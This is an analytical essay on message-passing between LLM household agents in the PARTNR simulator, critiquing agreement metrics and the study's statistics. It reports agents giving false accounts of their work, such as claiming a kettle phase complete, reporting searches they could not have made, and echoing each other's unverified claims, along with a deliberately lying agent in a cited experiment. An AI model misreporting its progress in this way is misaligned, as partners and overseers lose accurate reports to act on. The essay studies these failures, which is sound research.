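As in PARTNR, the receiver in Gong and colleagues' setting reads its partner's words and its own evidence in the same prompt. A confident message could therefore plausibly outweigh what a PARTNR agent's own world graph shows. The effect is unlikely to be the same size, because Gong and colleagues' questions have short, checkable answers, and their receivers had excellent evidence but no chance to look for more. A household agent can walk to the entryway and look, but it often has no evidence about an object when the message arrives. Gong and colleagues' receivers relied on messages most when they had no evidence of their own.

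A house can also change during a task, unlike the passages used to answer a question. The human found no kettle in the kitchen, as expected if the robot had already moved it, so it was reasonable to believe the robot's first message. The human's reply at step 3 is harder to defend, because it "corrected" the robot by saying that the kettle phase was already complete, even though the robot's second message had undercut the robot's own claim.

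Some newer models judge their partners much better when they know how likely the partner is to be wrong. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. The prompt stated how the partner behaved and what each option cost. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97 per cent of scenarios, and the other models did so in 57 to 82 per cent. When models made mistakes about checking, they usually checked too much. In 32 scenarios where checking was not worthwhile, Claude Sonnet 5 checked 29 times. Excessive trust is therefore not a fixed trait of language models, but agents in PARTNR don't know how often their partner is wrong.

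### What "got it" confirms

People in conversation build up *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share. The psychologist Herbert Clark and several colleagues developed a theory of how this happens. As *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) summarizes it, a statement becomes common ground only after the participants have given each other enough evidence that they have understood and accepted it. An acknowledgement such as "got it" can provide this evidence.

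Even between people, a listener's acceptance of a statement is only evidence that it is true. It counts as evidence because a listener who knew better would normally object, and its strength depends on what the listener knows and whether they thought about the statement.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's agents use tags to mark a message's purpose, and the confirmation tag covers two different acts, accepting a plan and confirming a fact. In the pineapple episode, the human accepted a plan when it wrote "Got it" and promised to wait for the robot's instructions. It had nothing to check, since it controlled whether it waited. In the kettle episode, the robot confirmed a fact about the house when it wrote "Got it, Phase 1 is complete" at step 5. It was well placed to check that fact, since it had never moved a kettle.

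Asking agents for more acknowledgements would not solve this. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were 77.5 per cent less likely than people to include acts that establish common ground, and often assumed it instead. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's agents readily used their tag for confirmations, but without the check that would have made an acknowledgement useful.

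*EnactToM* (2026) describes a similar failure among three household agents. One agent did not know where a picture frame belonged, guessed cabinet_40 and asked another agent to put it there. The second agent did so, reported the placement and asked whether the other tasks were complete. The first agent replied that all goals were complete, including the frame on cabinet_40. Only the third agent knew that the frame belonged on cabinet_43, and it passed this on too late. The second agent's report was true, but it was not evidence that cabinet_40 was the right place, so the first agent was still relying on its own guess when it said the goal was complete.

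### Claims that return to their author

The robot's claim that the kettle had moved came back to it in the same way. The robot made the claim at step 1 and contradicted it at step 2. The human repeated it at step 3, and the robot accepted it at step 5. To the robot, a partner working elsewhere in the house appeared to have confirmed the claim, but the human's only source was the robot. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) calls such a message a relay, as opposed to a new observation.

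A small calculation shows what the difference is worth. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, studied reports that are each right 65 per cent of the time. If a claim starts at even odds, one report in its favour raises its probability to 65 per cent. A second, independent report raises it to about 78 per cent:

(0.65 ÷ 0.35)² = 3.45, and 3.45 ÷ (1 + 3.45) = 0.78

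If the second report only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 65 per cent. Shao and colleagues told the models which reports shared a source and how strongly they depended on each other. Even so, when the reports from each source always agreed, Claude Haiku 5.5 came closer to the correct probability when it was told to count each source once, so it had not been weighing the copies properly without that instruction. The stronger Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right about independent reports without the instruction, and following it made their answers worse.

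Repetition alone can make an agent much more likely to accept a claim. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), the small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6 per cent of false claims about invented people after one report and 71 per cent after three copies of it. For Phi-4, another small model, acceptance rose from 21 to 90 per cent. Gemini Pro, which could also answer "unsure", accepted 11 per cent after one report, 59 per cent after three copies and 100 per cent after three reports in different words. The result for reworded reports is the most relevant to dialogue, because agents usually rephrase what they repeat. The kettle claim, for example, came back reworded and tagged as a correction.

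Two agents can also reinforce each other's guesses without any echo. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that receivers adopt a source's error more often when the error matches an answer they already find plausible. In Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's pairs, both agents run the same model and start from the same instruction. If that instruction leads one agent to expect a kettle in the kitchen, the other will probably find the idea plausible too.

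In larger groups, a claim can keep influencing agents after the one that made it has left. Yan and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.5, but had the lying agent leave after its first testimony. Most of the remaining four agents reached the right answer in about 37 of 120 runs, compared with 93 of 120 when the departing agent gave no testimony. In the final round, 273 honest agents across the 120 runs still referred to the false testimony, and 197 accepted its conclusion. The original lie was deliberate and carefully constructed, unlike a household agent's mistake, but the agents that kept it going were honest and trying to help.

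A receiver cannot always detect an echo by reading the reports more carefully. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proved that the same set of reports can come from copying or independent observation, and that the two cases can call for different conclusions. A receiver that gets only the reports cannot tell which case it is in. The robot also had its own action history, which showed that it had never picked up a kettle.

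## Measuring agreement with and without ungrounded references

Two agents can agree about what is in a house because both have seen it, or because one has told the other. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür measure these separately. *Observation convergence* compares only what the agents have seen for themselves:

observation convergence = entities both agents have observed ÷ entities either agent has observed

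*Belief convergence* is the same fraction for the belief sets, which also contain every entity that an agent's partner has named to it:

belief convergence = entities in both belief sets ÷ entities in either belief set

Mathematicians call this kind of fraction a Jaccard overlap. It is 0 when two sets have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical.

The *pooled alignment gap* is belief convergence minus observation convergence. A positive gap means that the messages left the agents with more in common than their own exploration did, and a negative gap means that they left them with less. The *grounded alignment gap* is the same difference with ungrounded references left out of the belief sets. These are the averages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the end of an episode:

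| Condition | Observation convergence | Belief convergence | Pooled gap | Grounded gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Costed messaging | 0.67 | 0.51 | −0.15 | +0.19 |
| Costed messaging, encouraging prompt | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.15 | +0.17 |
| Free messaging | 0.65 | 0.61 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Free messaging, encouraging prompt | 0.75 | 0.63 | −0.07 | +0.12 |

Silent agents receive no messages, so each one's belief set equals its observation set and both gaps are zero. In every messaging condition, the pooled gap is negative and the grounded gap is positive. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür call this change of sign "the key diagnosis". They take it to mean that messages about observed things bring the agents' beliefs together, and that ungrounded references then reverse the gain. However, only the pooled gap's sign is informative, because that gap could have been positive,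 while the formula for the grounded gap rules out a negative value.

Some of the published figures also conflict. For costed messaging with the encouraging prompt, the text gives a pooled gap of −0.10 and the table gives −0.15, and Dongre and Hakkani-Tür repeat both numbers on their poster. The table is probably right, since 0.57 − 0.72 = −0.15. For free messaging with the encouraging prompt, the gap should be 0.63 − 0.75 = −0.12, but the table gives −0.07. Rounding explains differences of 0.01 elsewhere in the table, but not this difference of 0.05. Neither conflict changes the sign of a gap, but they leave it unclear whether encouraging the agents to write more narrowed or widened the pooled gap.

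Another problem is that the formal definition of a mention covers only real entities. Taken literally, it would mean that the whole negative pooled gap came from real things that nobody had seen yet.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot and the simulated human have each seen 20 entities, 16 of which both have seen. Together they have seen 24, so observation convergence is 16 ÷ 24 = 0.67, as it was under costed messaging. The robot then sends a message naming two things that only it has seen and four that neither has seen.

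The human's belief set grows from 20 entities to 26. The robot's stays at 20 because a message adds nothing to its sender's belief set. The robot's set already contained the two observed entities, so the number of entities in both sets rises from 16 to 18. The four unseen entities are only in the human's set, so the number in at least one set rises from 24 to 28.

| What counts | In both sets | In either set | Convergence | Gap |
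|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 16 | 24 | 0.67 | |
| All six mentions | 18 | 28 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Ungrounded mentions left out | 18 | 24 | 0.75 | +0.08 |
| All mentions, after the human repeats the four unseen entities | 22 | 28 | 0.79 | +0.12 |

The second and third rows reproduce the change of sign in Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's results. In the last row, the human has replied and repeated the four unseen handles, which puts them in the robot's belief set too. The agents now score 0.79, higher than the 0.75 they would have scored if the robot had named only the two things it had seen.

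Messages can even raise the score without conveying any new information. If the robot names only the four unseen entities and the human repeats them, belief convergence rises from 0.67 to 20 ÷ 28 = 0.71. Two agents can therefore increase their measured agreement by inventing a counter and both talking about it.

This makes it hard to compare costed and free messaging. The pooled gap is much closer to zero under free messaging (−0.05 against −0.15), which could mean less harm. But agents with free messaging also exchanged more messages per episode (13 against four), giving them more chances to repeat each other's handles, and they used fewer handles overall. Both differences would shrink the gap, and the published averages are not enough to separate these explanations.

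Repetition also casts doubt on Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's view that leaving out references in ordinary words makes their estimate conservative. Including these references would make the pooled gap more negative if only one agent named each object. But "the lamp" comes from an instruction that both agents have read, and both wrote about the lamp in the kettle episode. Once both have named it, the lamp is in both belief sets and raises belief convergence.

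### When the pooled gap turns negative

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür do not say what mixture of messages would produce a positive gap, but their definitions settle the matter. Four quantities are needed:

- *I* is the number of entities that both agents have observed.
- *U* is the number that at least one agent has observed.
- *k* is the number that one agent has observed and the other knows only from a message.
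- *n* is the number of ungrounded entities that one agent has named and the other has not repeated.

Each of the *k* entities is already part of *U*, so it adds to the top of the fraction only. Each of the *n* entities adds to the bottom only. The pooled gap is positive when

(I + k) ÷ (U + n) > I ÷ U

Multiplying both sides by U × (U + n) gives IU + kU > IU + nI. Subtracting IU leaves kU > nI, which is the same as

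k ÷ n > I ÷ U

The right-hand side is observation convergence. When it is 0.67, the agents need at least two newly shared real entities for every three ungrounded ones to keep the gap from being negative. In the worked example the ratio was 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, which is too low.

The agents in the experiment were much further from this threshold. The number of handles that only the sender had seen, divided by the number that neither agent had seen, was 59 ÷ 337 = 0.18 under costed messaging and 31 ÷ 245 = 0.13 under free messaging. These ratios only roughly approximate *k* ÷ *n*, because the counts include repeated mentions of the same entity. Still, they are so low that a negative pooled gap is unsurprising.

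Repetition by the partner changes the condition. If *m* ungrounded entities have been named by both agents, each adds one to the top and one to the bottom of the fraction, and the gap is positive when

k + m × (1 − observation convergence) > n × observation convergence

Because observation convergence is 0.67, an unseen entity that both agents have named raises the gap one third as much as a true report does.

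### Why the grounded gap is never negative

Leaving out ungrounded references makes *n* and *m* zero, so the formula becomes much simpler:

grounded gap = (I + k) ÷ U − I ÷ U = k ÷ U

Neither *k* nor *U* can be negative, so the gap can't be either. Every entity left in the belief sets has been seen by at least one agent, so the denominator already includes it, and a message can only add it to the numerator. One handle for an object the receiver never sees is enough to make the gap positive. The positive grounded gaps therefore show only that each messaging condition contained at least one such handle, and almost all the messages could still have been useless.

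Their size is informative. The largest possible grounded gap is the share of entities that only one agent has seen, or 1 minus observation convergence. Under costed messaging this was 0.33, and the messages covered 0.19, or 58 per cent of it. With the encouraging prompt the figure was 61 per cent. Under free messaging it was 17 per cent, rising to 48 per cent with the encouraging prompt. By this measure, costed messages filled in much more of what the partner had missed. Part of the difference may arise because the agents tended to use ordinary words when messages were free, and the rule counts only news written as handles.

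Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe both gaps as changes relative to silent agents exploring the same house, but they calculate them by subtracting the messaging agents' own observation convergence, which was far below the silent agents' 0.92. Adding each grounded gap back to its own observation convergence gives 0.86 and 0.89 for costed messaging, and 0.71 and 0.87 for free messaging. All four are below 0.92, so even with every ungrounded reference left out, the agents that could talk ended up with less in common than the silent agents.

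The talking agents' lower observation convergence is not necessarily a failure, because agents that divide up a search see fewer of the same things. If each explores half the house and reports everything it finds, observation convergence is 0 and belief convergence is 1. The silent agents' high score may partly reflect wasted effort, since they often went after the same target. But the talking agents may also have explored less before they stopped. End-of-episode averages are not enough to distinguish a good division of labour from an incomplete search, although the total number of entities each pair found would help.

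### How the gaps change during an episode

The silent agents' observation convergence rose steadily as they explored. Under costed messaging, the pooled gap started positive and fell to −0.15. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that the messages aligned the agents early on, before hallucinated references built up. They add that free messaging shows the same pattern "with larger magnitude", which is hard to reconcile with its final gap of only −0.05.

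Ungrounded references probably did build up, but the gap would have fallen even if the messages had been equally good throughout. The agents start in different rooms, so observation convergence is low at first and almost any real news makes the gap positive. Suppose the robot sends the message from the worked example, with its two real reports and four ungrounded references, much earlier, when each agent has seen five entities and they have only one in common. Observation convergence is then 1 ÷ 9 = 0.11 and belief convergence becomes 3 ÷ 13 = 0.23, so the pooled gap is +0.12. In the worked example, where the agents had seen more, the same message produced a gap of −0.02.

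True reports also stop counting once the receiver checks them. If the human in the worked example looks at the two things the robot reported, observation convergence rises to 18 ÷ 24 = 0.75. Belief convergence stays at 0.64, because the human's belief set already contained both. The pooled gap falls from −0.02 to −0.11, and the grounded gap falls from +0.08 to zero. Both gaps look worse, although the human has confirmed two true reports and nobody has sent another message. A receiver that checked every report by looking would always end with a grounded gap of zero.

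Forecast references can instead raise the pooled gap. Suppose the four unseen entities are objects named in the instruction, and the robot later finds them all. The agents have now observed 28 entities between them, 16 of them in common, so observation convergence drops to 0.57. The human's belief set already includes the four objects and the robot has now seen them, so belief convergence is 22 ÷ 28 = 0.79. The pooled gap rises from −0.02 to +0.21. If the human finds the four objects instead, the gap ends at +0.07, because the human's mention of them never reached the robot. In either case, the forecast references no longer lower the score because one of the agents has now observed the objects.

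An invented reference can never be absorbed in this way, because nobody can find the object. A reference to a real lamp also goes unabsorbed if the agents fail to find it. The pooled gap at the end of an episode therefore depends partly on how well the search went. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür use the negative gap to explain why the agents completed fewer tasks, but unsuccessful searches may themselves make the gap more negative by leaving more forecasts unconfirmed.

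### What the observation sets seem to contain

The formula for the grounded gap can also be used to estimate how many entities the observation sets held. If the 59 handles that only the sender had seen come from the 80 shared episodes, there were about 0.74 per episode, and each could add at most one to *k*. For *k* ÷ *U* to average 0.19, the agents' combined observations in a typical episode with such handles can have held only about four entities (0.74 ÷ 0.19).

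The pooled figures give a looser limit that does not depend on how the researchers decided which references were grounded. Belief convergence was 0.51 and observation convergence was 0.67, so ungrounded entities must have increased the total by at least 31 per cent. The agents made about 4.2 ungrounded mentions per episode, so the combined observations contained at most about 13 entities. If the counts cover only half as many episodes, the estimates of mentions and entities both double.

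PARTNR's houses contain far more than this. Szlatincsán and colleagues found that episodes in the validation set, from which Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also took their tasks, average 11.7 rooms, 56.3 pieces of furniture and 5.4 movable objects. If both agents had known the rooms and furniture from the start, and their observation sets had included them, they would have shared at least 68 of about 73 entities. Observation convergence would then have been around 0.93 even if the agents had found completely different objects, but the messaging pairs scored between 0.65 and 0.75.

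The simplest explanation is that the sets held little besides movable objects, although Dongre and Hakkani-Tür define them as all the nodes in a graph of rooms, furniture and objects. If so, every handle for a room or a piece of furniture counted as ungrounded, even if both agents knew it well. An accurate and useful report that toy_pineapple_0 is on counter_68 in kitchen_1 would then add one newly shared entity and two ungrounded ones, a ratio of 0.5, which would lower belief convergence for a typical pair.

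This explanation would also change how we read the toy pineapple episode. The two ungrounded handles in the robot's report would be kitchen_1 and counter_68, and the two that only the sender had seen would be the toys. The same assignment fits the counts for the robot's next message, which left out kitchen_1. If so, the robot had seen the toy food, and its claim that the toys were side by side might have been true.

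The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from averages and one episode. A list of the entities in a single pair of observation sets would settle the question. Ordinary references to furniture may contribute as much to the negative pooled gap as hallucinated objects do.

### What a list of names leaves out

Both measures compare only which entities the agents know about, although a world graph, as Szlatincsán and colleagues describe it, also records each object's position and state. Messages about these things can be true or false without affecting either gap. The next table shows what happens immediately after a message arrives, assuming that observation convergence is between 0 and 1 and that neither agent has named the object before, except in the last row:

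| Message | Pooled gap | Grounded gap |
|---|---|---|
| True report of an object that only the sender has seen | Rises | Rises |
| Wrong location for an object that both have seen | No change | No change |
| True report that the sender has moved an object that both have seen | No change | No change |
| False report that a lamp both have seen is switched on | No change | No change |
| Mention of a real object that neither has seen | Falls | No change |
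| Mention of an object that does not exist | Falls | No change |
| Partner's repetition of a nonexistent object's handle | Rises | No change |

The measures' most serious omission may be reports about moved objects, because household tasks consist largely of moving things. Szlatincsán and colleagues point out that an agent's picture of the house goes out of date when its partner changes something out of sight. The partner can correct this with a message. But if both agents saw a cup before the robot moved it, the robot's report mentions only things both have already seen, so it adds nothing to either measure.

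The pooled gap also does not depend on whether an unseen object exists. In the worked example, belief convergence is 0.64 whether the four unseen entities are real or invented, even though 15 per cent of the human's 26-entity belief set is false if they are invented.

Researchers who study human teams already measure agreement and accuracy separately. *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) studied 71 combat teams in the Singapore Armed Forces, each with seven or eight soldiers and a leader. Team members rated how closely related each pair of 14 statements about their tasks and equipment was. A program turned each person's ratings into a network, with links between the statements that the person considered closely related. Lim and Klein measured agreement between two members as the proportion of all the links in their networks that both networks shared. They measured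 accuracy by comparing each member's network with the average network of three experienced army captains.

Three weeks later, assessors scored the teams on six combat exercises. Performance had a correlation of 0.29 with similarity and 0.42 with accuracy, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each measure helped to predict performance when Lim and Klein included both in the same analysis. Similarity and accuracy were also correlated (0.57), as expected, because people who are all correct must largely agree. But a team can also share models that are "similar but nevertheless quite inaccurate".

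These soldiers' networks represented general ideas about how a team works, so the correlations don't show how much agreement matters in a simulated kitchen. The method is still useful. Every soldier rated the same 14 statements, so the networks differed only in their links, and an overlap based on the statements alone would have been 1 for every team.

The same approach would work for world graphs. Suppose both agents know about toy_pineapple_0, counter_68 and counter_69, but the robot believes the pineapple is on counter_68 and the human believes it is on counter_69. The overlap of entities is 3 ÷ 3 = 1, and the overlap of locations is 0 ÷ 2 = 0. Comparing each belief with the pineapple's location in the simulator would also show which agent was right. To include claims made in messages, researchers would have to extract whole statements, such as "the pineapple is on counter_68", not just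 names.

A single score also combines disagreements that need different remedies. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) sort them into four kinds in *Are you with me?*. An omission is something that one team member knows and the other does not. A contradiction occurs when one member believes something and the other believes its opposite. A false belief conflicts with the known facts, and an unsupported belief is one that the available information neither confirms nor refutes. In the worked example, the belief sets differ by ten entities after the robot's message. Six are omissions, because one agent has seen them and the other has not heard of them, and four are unsupported beliefs. Belief convergence counts all ten the same way, although more reporting would fix the omissions and might add more unsupported beliefs.

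Kowalyshyn and Scheutz tried their scheme on 20 pairs of people playing a video game. One player held written descriptions of the targets, and the other had binoculars for finding them. A language model found 1,447 discrepancies in their conversations and classified most as omissions. False and unsupported beliefs were rare. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's agents seem to have shown the opposite pattern, but the counts are not comparable, because the players stood on the same tower and the model was classifying differences in beliefs, goals and commitments, not handles.

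The simulator makes this kind of scheme possible. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz note that an observer can recognize a false belief only when there is an authoritative record of the facts. Rescue teams often have no such record, but PARTNR's simulator always records which entities exist, their locations, and which steps have been completed.

The best available evidence on how much a higher overlap would help the agents comes from agents that never talked. Szlatincsán and colleagues gave each agent its own view, then tested a version in which the simulator synchronized the agents' object records whenever they were in the same room. After each synchronization, both agents knew about the same objects and had the correct position and state for each one. No conversation could match this, because no information was lost, delayed or false.

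Complete and accurate agreement about objects mostly saved time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite needed 25 per cent fewer simulator steps and DeepSeek V3.2 23 per cent fewer, but their success rates changed by no more than half a percentage point. For the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate fell from 60.9 to 54.3 per cent and the number of steps rose. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that this model could not infer why new objects had appeared in its records, because nothing marked them as coming from its partner. They ran each configuration only once, on 1,000 tasks, so small differences are uncertain. But if complete agreement hardly changed the success of the stronger models, a somewhat lower overlap is unlikely to explain a large rise in failures by itself.

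## From a false statement to a failed task

The kettle episode barely affects the measures of agreement, because the agents referred to almost everything in ordinary words. Their messages are more informative, and Dongre and Hakkani-Tür published 12 of the 34. They come from a run in which two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet messaged each other freely. That pair satisfied none of the propositions in PARTNR's scoring program, whereas a pair using the same model without messages satisfied 83.3 per cent on the same task.

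### The kettle episode, message by message

The task has four phases. In each of the first three, the agents bring one object to the entryway, and in the last they put all three on the dining room chair.

At step 1, the robot claimed to have finished the first phase while the simulated human reported that it could not find the kettle in the kitchen. At step 2, they again sent messages at the same time. The human confirmed that the first phase was complete and turned to the lamp, while the robot contradicted its earlier claim by writing that it did not yet know the kettle's name or location.

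The human "corrected" the robot instead of asking which of its two statements was true, and the robot went back to the false claim at step 5. According to Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's notes, the agents kept switching between the accurate account and the false one for the next seven messages.

At step 8 both agents suggested giving up on the lamp and moving on. The robot wrote that it had explored the living room, a bedroom and a closet, and the human wrote that it had explored every room. At step 12 the robot proposed skipping the backpack as well and going straight to the last phase with whatever was in the entryway. One step later it reported finding nothing there "besides the electric kettle that was moved there in Phase 1", and said it would carry the kettle to the dining room.

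It was the human that eventually reported moving the kettle. At step 405 it wrote that it had retrieved the kettle from the entryway, and at step 764 that it was placing the kettle on a chair. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür mark the second report as false. The run continued until the agents used up their step budget.

### Why the kettle claim is only part of the explanation

The instruction describes six placements, three in the entryway and three on the chair. The silent pair scored 83.3 per cent, or five sixths, so it probably completed five of them. If so, it must have found all three objects, because missing any one would have left two placements undone. This is further evidence that the kettle was real, despite Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's note, and that the robot's mention of it was a forecast reference.

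The false claim about the kettle directly affected only two of the six placements. The pair missed the other four because it gave up on the lamp and the backpack, which the silent pair had apparently found.

The agents gave up after reporting searches they can hardly have made. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür count time in simulator steps, and the human later took 359 steps to get from the entryway to the dining room chair, so neither agent could have explored several rooms by step 8. Even the human's opening report about the kitchen came too early for a search, although the human may have started there and looked around.

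In a false search report, as in a false completion claim, the agent says it has done something it hasn't. The damage is also similar, because the partner comes to believe there is no point in looking. A check for ungrounded references would flag "the lamp" in these messages, but the harm came from the statement that someone had looked for it everywhere, not from the mention of the lamp.

Free messaging may encourage such statements because the model writes its message before the simulator returns the result of the accompanying action. At step 1 the robot may have issued a command to move the kettle and announced the outcome it expected. The command would have failed at once for lack of a handle, which fits the robot's complaint at step 2. Under costed messaging, an agent writes only after seeing the result of its previous action.

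The messages may also have cut the searches short. Each message triggers a new planning decision, and this pair exchanged at least 17 messages in its first 13 steps. If each new decision replaces the skill in progress, an agent could start exploring the living room and stop a step or two later. The command would still appear in its history, where the model could mistake it for a finished search. The agents' action histories would show whether this happened.

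### Plans, early stops and repeated messages

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also found in the logs that, under costed messaging, agents often committed to plans involving objects neither had seen. The successful toy pineapple episode may have included such a plan, so the pattern is not always harmful. It becomes harmful when the agents treat the plan as a description of the house, as the kettle pair did when it built its last phase around an object it had never located.

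In several runs with costed messaging, one agent reported that a phase was complete, its partner confirmed this, and both stopped making new decisions with part of the task still to do. In the silent runs of the same episodes, the agents kept working and finished the task. These comparisons are the best evidence in the study that a false claim can make a pair fail a task it could otherwise complete, although Dongre and Hakkani-Tür don't say how many such runs there were.

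Free messaging produced cascades of nearly identical messages, such as the two reports at step 8 that the lamp could not be found. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür did not see these cascades under costed messaging. Even free copies require extra computation if each one triggers a new decision by the partner. They also lengthen the partner's prompt and make a mistaken report look better supported to a model that treats repetition as evidence.

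On their poster, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür combine these patterns into a typical sequence: the agents plan around something unseen, confirm progress that never happened, pass on the false belief and stop with the task incomplete. The kettle pair followed most of this sequence but ran out of steps instead of stopping early. Without counts for the individual patterns, it is unclear how many of the failed tasks they explain.

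### Success and conflict in all conditions

The main results for Sonnet cover five conditions. *Partial completion* is the average share of a task's propositions that the agents satisfied, and *action conflict* is the share of joint decisions in which both agents chose the same action on the same target.

| Condition | Success | Partial completion | Action conflict | Messages per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
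| Silent | 70.6% | 75.5% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Costed messaging | 52.9% | 71.6% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Costed messaging, encouraging prompt | 47.1% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 4.2 |
| Free messaging | 41.2% | 52.0% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
| Free messaging, encouraging prompt | 39.2% | 41.0% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

The silent agents made the same choice almost every time, as expected of two copies of one model with the same instruction. They also completed the most tasks. Messaging nearly eliminated these duplicate choices, but the success rate fell by 18 percentage points under costed messaging and 29 under free messaging.

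The turns that agents used on messages are unlikely to be the main cause of the failures, because success was 12 points lower when messages didn't use up turns than when they did. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing turns, however, because letting agents send messages without using turns also changed when they wrote their reports and more than tripled the number of messages.

Encouraging the agents to talk did not improve success either. Under costed messaging, this was a weak test because the prompt raised the average only from 3.8 messages to 4.2. Under free messaging, the prompt added almost six messages per episode and reduced conflict from 22.4 to 1.4 per cent, but success fell slightly.

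The table can also be used to work out how far the agents got in the tasks they failed. A successful task has a partial completion of 1, so the average for the failed ones is

completion of failed tasks = (partial completion − success) ÷ (1 − success)

This gives 17 per cent for silent agents, 40 per cent for costed messaging, 18 per cent for free messaging, and only 3 per cent for free messaging with the encouraging prompt. Many of the failures under costed messaging were therefore closer to completion, as one would expect if some pairs stopped too early. Pairs with free messaging and the encouraging prompt either finished the task or achieved almost nothing, like the kettle pair. Early stopping cannot fully explain their failures unless they stopped before doing any useful work.

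Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also compared costed messaging with silence for the two other models. They give two sets of figures for Sonnet, one on their poster and one in their paper. The changes below are in percentage points:

| Model | Success | Partial completion | Action conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (poster) | −17.7 | −3.9 | −92.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (paper's model comparison) | −10.0 | −21.8 | −83.3 |
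| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −36.8 | −33.1 | −60.2 |
| Mistral Large | −5.0 | −1.2 | −40.5 |

All three models duplicated less work but also succeeded less often when they could send messages. Haiku's drop in success amounted to more than a third of all tasks, while Mistral's was small and could be due to chance.

The two rows for Sonnet suggest different kinds of failure. In the poster's figures, which match the main results, success fell much more than partial completion, so the agents were leaving tasks nearly finished. In the other set, partial completion fell twice as much as success, so the agents also made less progress on the tasks they failed. The evidence for near misses under costed messaging therefore depends on which figures are right.

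### Sample sizes and step budgets

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's main results include a success rate of 70.6 per cent, which is impossible with either number of episodes they report. Their text gives 100 episodes for these results, and the caption gives 80. With 100 episodes, every success rate would be a whole percentage. With 80, 56 successes would be 70.0 per cent and 57 would be 71.3 per cent.

Of the sample sizes up to 100, only 51 fits all five success rates. At that size, the silent agents would have completed 36 tasks. The pairs with costed messaging would have completed 27 under the ordinary prompt and 24 under the encouraging one, and the pairs with free messaging would have completed 21 and 20. Haiku's change of −36.8 points does not fit 80 tasks either, because a difference of 29 tasks would be 36.3 points and 30 would be 37.5.

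A smaller sample makes some of the comparisons much weaker. With the encouraging prompt, the agents completed three fewer tasks under costed messaging and one fewer under free messaging. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür nevertheless report a p-value of 0.006 for the difference of three. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conditions had the same effect.

They used a paired Wilcoxon test, which for outcomes of success or failure considers only the tasks whose outcome changed. The strongest possible evidence from a net loss of three is that three tasks went from success to failure and none went the other way. Three coin tosses all land on the same side a quarter of the time:

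2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

The same problem affects their claim that success fell significantly (p < 0.01) for every model. Mistral lost 5 points on 80 tasks, a net loss of four tasks, and the lowest p-value the exact test can give for that is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. An approximate version of the test gives lower values, about 0.08 for a net loss of three tasks and 0.05 for four, but these are still well above the published values. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür may have tested another outcome, such as partial completion.

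The large differences are more reliable. Silent agents completed 15 more tasks than agents with free messaging and nine more than agents with costed messaging. The strength of the evidence for the nine-task gap depends on how many tasks succeeded only with messages. At least one task, the toy pineapple pair, did.

The conflict between the two published step budgets, 10,000 and 2,000, matters too, because duplicated work does less harm when the budget is large. Chang and colleagues' silent pairs needed 3,295 steps on average, so a limit of 2,000 would have stopped many of them before they finished and given a clear advantage to agents that divided the work. With 10,000 steps, two agents can go after the same cup and still have time for everything else.

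### How often a false claim sinks a task

*MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted false completion claims in another set of simulated household tasks, where teams of agents exchanged messages before acting. In *parallel* tasks, all the agents could enter every room, while in *sequential* tasks, each agent had its own rooms and had to hand objects to the others.

False completion claims appeared in 1.0 per cent of parallel runs and 1.5 per cent of sequential ones. None of the runs with such a claim succeeded. Liu and colleagues describe this as a drop in success of 73.7 per cent in parallel tasks and 40.9 per cent in sequential tasks, but these are percentage points. Because no run with a false claim succeeded, each figure equals the success rate of the runs without one, and the relative drop was 100 per cent in both cases.

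Liu and colleagues illustrate the category with an example instead of a definition. An agent announced that all the items were on the bathroom counter and that the task was complete, and every agent then waited until the run ended. If they counted only claims that made the whole team stop, failure was almost guaranteed in the cases they counted. They may have left out false claims that a partner noticed and corrected, which would be the best evidence of how often a team can recover.

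The numbers are also small. Liu and colleagues analysed the agents' messages in 2,097 parallel and 1,218 sequential runs. If the counts of failures come from the same runs, there were about 21 false claims in parallel tasks and 18 in sequential ones. These claims would account for roughly 4 per cent of the failed parallel runs and between 2 and 3 per cent of the failed sequential ones. Preventing all of them would raise overall success by about 0.7 percentage points in parallel tasks (1.0 per cent × 73.7) and 0.6 in sequential tasks, assuming the affected runs would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest.

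This is far less than the 18 or 29 points that Sonnet lost in PARTNR. False completion claims could still explain much of that loss if they were more common there. They may well have been, because Liu and colleagues' prompts include how much of the task the agents have completed, and the PARTNR planner's prompt does not. Liu and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted claims that the whole task was done, whereas the kettle robot claimed to have finished only one phase.

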